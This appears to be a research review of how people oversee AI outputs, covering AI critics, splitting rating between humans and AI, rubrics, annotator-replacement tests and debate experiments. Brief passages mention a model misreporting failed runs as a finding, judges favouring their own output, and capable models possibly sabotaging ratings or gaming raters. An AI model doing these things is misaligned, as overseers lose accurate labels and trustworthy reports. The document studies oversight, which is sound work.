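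By October 2025 this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. An edit shows that someone took the comment seriously, though the comment may still have been wrong.

Developers have been less receptive to CodeRabbit, a competing product. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that they accepted 36.4% of its reviews, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They rejected 35.8% of its reports of functional defects as invalid. The acceptance rate had risen since the product's release.

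If developers could filter out false comments automatically, they could let critics report more. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. They collected real review comments on popular open-source projects and made some of the correct ones false by reversing a word, changing a name or attaching the comment to the wrong code. The best general-purpose model they tested, GLM-5.3, accepted nearly 99% of the correct comments but caught only 27 of the 130 false ones. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 64% for approving every comment. A smaller model they trained for the task caught 49 of the false comments and accepted as many correct ones as GLM-5.3 did.

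### A hundred answers with and without a critic

Suppose a rater has to accept or reject 100 answers about tenancy law, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. Working alone, the rater catches 5 of the 20 flaws and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound answers. The rater then tries two AI critics, a cautious one that reports only problems to which it assigns a fairly high probability and an exhaustive one that reports anything that might be wrong. The catch rates for the rater alone and with the cautious critic are close to those Saunders and colleagues found for planted flaws. The other numbers are invented.

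| | Flaws caught, out of 20 | Sound answers rejected, out of 80 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| With the cautious critic | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| With the exhaustive critic | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The exhaustive critic helps the rater catch the most flaws, but it also leads the rater to reject 12 more sound answers, so the labels get worse overall. Compared with the cautious critic, it helps the rater catch 3 more flaws but leads to 10 more wrong rejections. That is worthwhile only if a missed flaw is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, which might be true for advice about blood thinners.

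Even the cautious critic can increase the total number of mistakes when flaws are rare. It raises the share of flaws caught from 25% to 45%, but also raises the share of sound answers rejected from 5% to 7.5%. If only 5 of the 100 answers were flawed, it would lead to one more caught flaw and 2.4 more wrong rejections on average. With these rates, the critic reduces total mistakes only if more than one answer in nine is flawed. As chatbots improve and flaws become rarer, critics therefore have to raise fewer false alarms to remain useful.

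An AI critic that invents different problems each time causes wrong rejections that are mostly noise, but if it regularly objects to the same harmless phrase, training will teach the chatbot to avoid that phrase. Raters may also catch fewer flaws than they would alone if they stop looking for errors whenever the critic finds none.

### When the pieces still need judgment

Dividing a task doesn't always produce questions with clear answers. The question about the landlord's deposit can be split into where the user lives, what the lease says and what deadline the law sets. But whether a scratched floor counts as normal wear is a matter of judgment, and two good lawyers might disagree about it.

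Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this is a serious problem for supervising AI systems that do safety research. One example is judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Current methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask, but experts are likely to disagree on questions like this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole safety assessment.

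They still think decomposition is useful if it is easier for people to judge each subtask correctly than to judge the whole task. They consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

That condition may not be enough when every subtask matters. Suppose a rater judges a whole report correctly 60% of the time, and the developer splits it into five much easier questions that the rater answers correctly 90% of the time. If the final verdict requires all five answers to be right and the mistakes are independent, the verdict is right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 95% per question, it would be right 77% of the time.

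Combining the answers can also go wrong when they depend on each other. Suppose four studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, all four are misleading only 0.16% of the time. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods don't handle this dependence well. A rater who checks one study at a time might not notice that the others share its assumption.

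### Choosing the setup

**Size of the subtasks.** A subtask should be small enough for a rater to check fully but include any context that could change the verdict, which for a passage from a novel might be the rest of the chapter. Smaller pieces take less time to read, but combining them takes more steps, and each step can lose information. A developer can compare several sizes by having someone read a few whole documents and check the combined verdicts from each size against those documents. If raters often answer "don't know", the pieces probably lack context or need a specialist.

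There is little direct evidence on when to show raters the critique, because both OpenAI experiments showed it from the start. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study of just four people, who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four raters notice the same problems, or it may have anchored them to a similar score.

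A sensible default is to record the rater's own verdict, then show the critique and allow a revision. The developer keeps both verdicts and, on items with known answers, can count how often the critique corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. This takes longer, and raters may be reluctant to change their first verdict. If these drawbacks are too great, the developer can use this order for a random sample and show the critique from the start for the rest.

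**Which comments to show.** Trębacz and colleagues show a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment then saves time on average if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. A critic that scores answers automatically during training can report problems that are less likely to be real, because no person has to read them.

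The developer can test an AI critic in the same way as a rater, using some answers with planted flaws and some sound ones. Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally, so the test should include some natural mistakes too. But people have already noticed the natural mistakes used in the test, so a critic that does well on them might still miss errors that people overlook.

The developer also has to test the rater and critic together, by adding false comments to some critiques and removing true ones from others. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts caught 51% of the planted errors where the judge reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something.

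Raters can reject an AI critic's false comments more easily if the critic has to give evidence, such as a quote of the clause it objects to, a citation of the law, or a test that makes the program fail. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic for AI coding agents that checks its feedback against the available evidence before sending it. The critic raised the agents' success rates by up to 15 percentage points on one benchmark, but the study didn't test it with human raters.

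## Dividing the rating between people and AI

When a critic is used, a person still gives the final verdict on every answer. A developer can instead give some or all of the verdicts to an AI rater. In the simplest arrangement, the AI rates everything. In another, it rates the items where its confidence is high, and people rate the rest. People can also consult material from the AI as they rate, such as web pages it has found, and a developer can combine this with splitting the items by confidence.

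### How DeepMind divided up fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online raters check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and also built an AI rater to do the same job. They trained a Gemini 1.5 Pro model to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, quote the most relevant passages, explain whether each claim was accurate and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict.

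The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 24 of 32 runs concluded that a sentence was accurate, the confidence was 0.75. Confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right, judged against gold labels from specially trained fact-checkers. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict wherever confidence was above 0.62 and used people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences.

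The table gives the number of correct verdicts. The counts follow from published percentages, so they could be off by one or two.

| Who rates | Correct on the 1,638 high-confidence sentences | Correct on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 | 169 | 87.7% |
| People alone | 1,346 | 200 | 80.6% |
| AI for high confidence, people for low | 1,513 | 200 | 89.3% |
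| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 91.3% |

The AI was right on 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. Giving these sentences to people therefore added about 30 correct verdicts (10.8% of 280), which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the evidence the AI had found added about 37 more correct verdicts.

The method's accuracy can't go much higher on this data. The AI was also wrong on about 125 high-confidence sentences, which no person checked. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences assigned to them, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

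Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. But a range of other thresholds also did better than the AI alone, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from a lucky choice.

### Following the AI into its mistakes

Over-reliance means following an AI assistant into errors that the rater would not have made alone. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output to find out what causes over-reliance. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so its figures are lower than those for majority votes. The 45% is estimated from the other numbers in its row.

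| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. On average, a rater who saw them for all 280 sentences would have gained 25 correct answers where the AI was right and lost 18 where it was wrong. A rater who saw only the evidence would have gained about 14 and lost none. Evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy.

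The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them. In a further test, they doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, but the over-reliance persisted. Showing another group two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, perhaps because raters ignored such a long text.

Evidence probably helps raters because a web page can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A program also checked that every quote appeared in the search results. A rater could still reach the wrong judgment if the AI selected only quotes that favored one side.

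If the AI were more accurate, showing raters its verdicts would be safer, but the raters would also add less. If the AI improved while the raters' accuracy rates stayed as they are in the table, raters would do better with the verdicts than with only the evidence once the AI was right on more than 74% of the sentences. Above 76%, though, the AI alone would be more accurate than an individual rater who saw its verdicts.

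### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with raters from the same pool, many of whom had checked a lot of sentences by then. Without any help, individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

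Dividing the work by confidence still helped, reaching 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. These results also cast some doubt on how much the evidence contributed to the earlier 91.3%. Some raters in that round had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%.

A developer should therefore keep testing an assistant after introducing it. One way is to hide the assistant on a random share of gold items and compare each rater's accuracy with and without it. Once the two accuracies are equal, the assistant only takes up raters' time. Every version that Jain and colleagues tried made raters slower.

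### When people and AI do better together

Earlier research gives reason to expect problems when a person makes the final decision with an AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive g means the combination did better.

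| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. In one set of experiments in the review, which used the same interface for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

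Rating looks like the kind of work that suffers when people and AI share it, because it usually involves choosing from fixed options. Tasks of that kind had an average g of −0.27. Tasks in which people created something averaged +0.19, although that figure could be due to chance. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

The review offers less evidence on dividing the items, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. Dividing items by confidence is meant to create the favorable case by finding the items on which people are still better, even though the AI is better overall.

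### A test on harder and more varied tasks

Finding those items can be difficult. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The researchers set aside one source on which the AI was almost always right, used part of the rest to choose thresholds, and tested them on the remaining 952 questions.

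The AI alone scored 68.9%, people's majority vote 49.9%, and the best division of the rating between them 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to about four questions and could easily be due to chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect division would therefore have scored about 78%, but the AI's confidence didn't show which questions to give to people. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On the 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, people scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%, whereas in the DeepMind study people beat the AI by 11 points on the low-confidence items.

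The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised their score on those 122 questions to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, because the AI's help did not make people do worse on the questions it got wrong.

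Giving people only the subtasks on which the AI had low confidence worked for some long documents but failed completely on deception. The AI had divided one conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and none were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

The participants were not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is only one small model. Experts might have added more on the graduate-level science questions. In the deception tasks, people tended to detect manipulation while the AI tended to detect technical threats. A developer could therefore try routing problems by type instead of by confidence, though this study didn't test that.

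### Writing the rules instead of the ratings

People can also decide what a good answer is and leave an AI rater to apply their decision. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, does this with a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it in light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI rater then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices just as it would from human labels. In the original version, AI labeled answers for harmlessness, while people still labeled them for helpfulness.

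Principles are broad, so the AI rater has to work out what each one means for a given answer. Expert rubrics leave less to interpretation. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria specific to each of 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. An AI rater decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

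A rubric replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones. An AI rater that can't be trusted to choose the safer answer about ibuprofen might still reliably detect whether an answer includes a question about blood thinners.

The doctors then use their judgment to choose the criteria and the points for each. Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question gives 7 points for asking about dangerous conditions, 5 for stating the usual dose and 3 for a friendly tone. Answer A, the friendly yes, earns 8 points, and answer B, which asks the questions, earns 7. If the doctors had given 10 points for asking, B would have scored higher. All three criteria are sensible, but an AI rater that applied them perfectly would still score the dangerous answer higher under the first set of points. A developer can look for such problems by having other doctors rank a sample of answers without the rubric and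 comparing their ranking with the scores.

Members of the public can help write principles too, as they did for Collective Constitutional AI. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep some role of this kind, because human values change and an AI can't be sure what people want in a completely new situation. Even if a very capable AI could predict what a panel would decide, the developer would still have to convene some panels to check its predictions, particularly on questions unlike any in the AI's training data.

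### A test for replacing a rater

Before an AI replaces human raters, a developer needs to know whether it rates at least as well as they do. This is hard to establish without gold labels. An AI that matches the raters' majority vote 70% of the time may be as good as a person, because individual raters also disagree with the majority, perhaps just as often.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the AI with individual raters:

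1. Have at least three people rate the same random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough. The AI rates them too.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count toward both.
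4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The AI beats the person if its share is still significantly higher.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the AI agrees better with the other raters on 13 of 100 items, the omitted person does on 18, and the two tie on 69. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 82% and the person's is 87%. The crowdworker allowance lowers the person's share to 77%, but the AI's 5-point lead is too small to be significant. The expert allowance lowers the person's share to 67% instead, which gives the AI a significant lead of 15 points.

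An AI can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the test is most lenient when those people are experts. This leniency makes sense if the aim is to save money on a large research dataset. If the AI will rate advice about blood thinners, the developer should choose a smaller allowance or none.

This test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens when hundreds of crowdworkers each rate only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's rating, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%.

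They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on judgments of persuasiveness or loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness task, so vague questions can't explain the AI's failure there.

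One image dataset had gold labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is harder to apply to preference labels. If people hardly agree with each other, replacing one of them with an AI barely changes the level of agreement, so even an AI that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement beyond chance is at least 0.2, on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that level.

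An AI can also pass the test by always siding with the larger group of raters, such as the healthy 60% in the ibuprofen example. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group that matters, which requires several raters from each.

Both versions test the AI by how well it agrees with people. They therefore can't detect a mistake that people and AI share, and an AI that knows more than the raters may fail the test. Gold labels avoid both problems where a developer can afford them.

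### The case against full replacement

Models may favor their own work, which is one objection to letting AI rate everything. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

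*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI rater might easily have made the same mistake and approved the report.

More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Jinming Yang and colleagues found that, across 20 models, greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it (reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI*, 2026). But this preference may depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges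 favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

A developer can measure an AI rater's bias toward its own work with pairs in which experts judged the human's work better than the AI's. If the model that wrote the AI's version chooses it more often than other companies' models do, it probably favors its own work. Using another company's model as the rater would then help, though both models may share other biases that AI raters have shown in earlier tests, such as preferring long answers and being influenced by the order in which answers appear.

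Errors like these matter more in an AI rater than in one person, because the same model may supply every label. Jain and colleagues add that a chatbot in training might learn to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses, and that this would be harder if people with different weaknesses also rated it. They also warn that very capable models could sabotage the ratings.

The strongest reply is that people are now often less accurate than AI. In the DeepMind study, people's majority vote was wrong on about 292 of the high-confidence sentences and the AI was wrong on 125, so giving those sentences to people as well would have added about 167 mistakes. The AI also did better on nearly every type of question that Xu and colleagues tried. Anyone who insists on human raters for such tasks has to explain why protection against errors that AIs share is worth the additional human errors.

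Auditing a small sample gives some of that protection at a lower cost, but the auditors should be specialists, or people with enough time and training to be more accurate than the AI. If ordinary raters had reviewed the high-confidence sentences, the AI would have been right in most of the disagreements, so replacing its labels with theirs would have lowered accuracy. The auditors also need to see a random selection that includes high-confidence items, because dividing the work by confidence never sends those to a person.

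### When a computer can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check the work instead of a person or an AI rater. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of the proof's length, tone or author. A rater who can't follow any of the argument can still rely on the result.

The program checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. This takes expertise, but usually much less than checking the whole proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

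Tests for code are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model to pass two easy tests made its wrong programs more convincing to people. More thorough tests would reduce this problem, so the expert's time is better spent writing them than reading each program.

Some alignment research can use automatic measurements too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, and used public benchmarks to judge which methods worked. The best methods also did well on a benchmark the copies had not used. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

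The researchers chose these problems because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these problems with work that is hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment could leave an AI's errors undetected. A benchmark also measures only the kinds of deception or flattery that its designers included.

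## Letting a person judge a debate between AI systems

No program can check the answers to most questions that people ask AI models. For these questions, a developer can use debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Debate could help a rater who would not find an error alone but can recognize it once the opposing system points it out.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly:

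1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most that was true and useful.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two systems can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as chess programs do. Because people's time is expensive, developers can train a reward model to predict the human judge's verdicts and use it to decide most debates. After training, they can use the debating model's opening answer without holding a debate.

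A debate can be short because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute to something the judge can check, instead of listing every argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose one system claims to know how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers, and its opponent says the count is wrong. The first system has to give a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the first system splits it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

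In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge with limited time can decide. A judge who checks an answer from a single system can decide only problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a class computer scientists call NP. With perfect debaters, the judge can decide problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models won't argue perfectly.

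"AI Safety via Debate" proposes a method that depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper reports a test of this claim in a simple game without people. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance, so debaters should commit to an answer at the start.

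### A debate about a story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had people write arguments about science fiction stories. In one story, an alien machine is carrying a group of humans through space. The question is whether its main concern is delivering them unharmed to its masters (answer A) or to the bounty hunters who are after them (answer B). Suppose the judge hasn't read the story and sees only what the debaters quote from it.

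The debater for B opens with a genuine quote in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. A's debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the machine: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." B's debater answers with a line that compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare.

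The dispute is now whether the story contains any bounty hunters. No quote can prove that it doesn't, but a single quote that mentions one would win the debate for B. B's debater has the whole story and a strong reason to look for such a quote, so if B's debater never produces one, the judge can reasonably conclude that none exists. The line about the snare doesn't help, because people who want to study captives might set a trap too.

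To reach the right verdict, the judge has to notice that B's second quote doesn't answer A's objection. A hurried judge might miss this and be impressed that B also had two quotes. The judge also needs software that confirms each quote, or B's debater could make one up.

### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that researchers can find out whether people judge debates well only by experimenting on people. They expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look could reach answers far beyond their own ability. If the judge accepts anything that fits a prejudice, training will teach the debaters to exploit that prejudice. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability and do harm below it, but they call this only an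 intuition, and they didn't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, so that research could begin before AI could argue well. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong one must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges and whether training helps, as earlier research had found for forecasting. In one of their informal trials, on theoretical computer science, the dishonest debater won because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake.

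Newer evidence suggests that the truth has little advantage when only one side speaks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well AI models could persuade people of true and false claims. People who were unsure found true and false claims equally persuasive, and false claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person. These conversations had no opponent to expose the false claims, so the results aren't evidence against debate, but they suggest that an unsure judge will depend heavily on the opposing debater.

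### Experiments with human judges

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and supported each argument with up to three quotes. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could search the story in that time. They were more accurate with the quotes than with the story alone, but adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

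The writers in that study hadn't responded to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments. They also kept only the better-performing half of the 32 judges in a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges still did slightly worse with the arguments than with only the story and quotes, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no difference.

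In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge couldn't read the story and saw only confirmed quotes from it. The judge could comment, ask questions and choose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

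Judges were now right ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter. But the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 took the experts' place. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

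A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges read three rounds of debate, up to 900 words in total, and again saw none of the story except quotes. With only the question and the two answers, judges were right 60% of the time.

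| Who argued | Could judges read the story? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, 2022 | For up to five minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotes without arguments) |
| Mostly student debaters, 2023 | No | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | No | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |

Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This is surprising because in Irving and Askell's trial, a question from the judge might have revealed the misunderstanding. Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test the effect of more persuasive debaters and consultants. The judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

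### Why the results differ

The judges in the later experiments couldn't read the story, so the debaters could give them information they couldn't get otherwise. The debaters also had more rounds to answer each other. In the 2022 experiments, judges could look for evidence themselves, and the quotes pointed them to the right passages. Jain and colleagues likewise found no benefit from two opposing AI reports in their fact-checking study.

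The studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments and quotes with judges who saw only the same quotes, which is a demanding test. The later studies mainly compared debate with consultancy. Some of debate's advantage in those studies may come from the judges seeing quotes chosen by both sides, and they might have done nearly as well with the quotes alone.

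A consultant who is wrong half the time is also an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, lying human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since judges averaged 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. If the consultant were instead a model that is right 90% of the time, and judges accepted its true and false claims at the same rates, they would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%). That is slightly more often than in the debates, but less than the 90% they would score by always believing the model.

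Michael and colleagues chose this comparison as a worst case. A model trained on ratings can learn to sound right instead of being right, and a developer who can't tell when that has happened can't assume the model is right 90% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps a judge deal with an untrustworthy expert, but weaker evidence about whether debate improves on an ordinary assistant.

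A fairer way to test whether the exchange between debaters helps is to compare debate with two consultants that argue separately, one for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were more accurate with models trained to debate than with the two consultants.

### Experiments with AI judges

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this research in 2024 by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks involving mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, but its advantage was small or absent when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

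Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without assigning any model to argue for a wrong answer. One model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. A weaker model, which also sees the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, called open consultancy, the first model defends the same solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing correct solutions with a score for recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

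| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Correct verdicts in debates where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 31% |
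| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts sampled, so the critic seems to have made it less careful. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

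In their other tests, the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain and later rounds added nothing measurable, so a debate may be no better than a single critique when the judge can see everything. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge, and to 3.3 points when the judge was a model as large as the debaters.

AI judges let researchers compare many versions of debate cheaply, and some results carry over to people. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI and human judges both did best with debate, followed by consultancy and then no help. But consultancy improved people's accuracy by 18 percentage points and the AI judges' by only 6.

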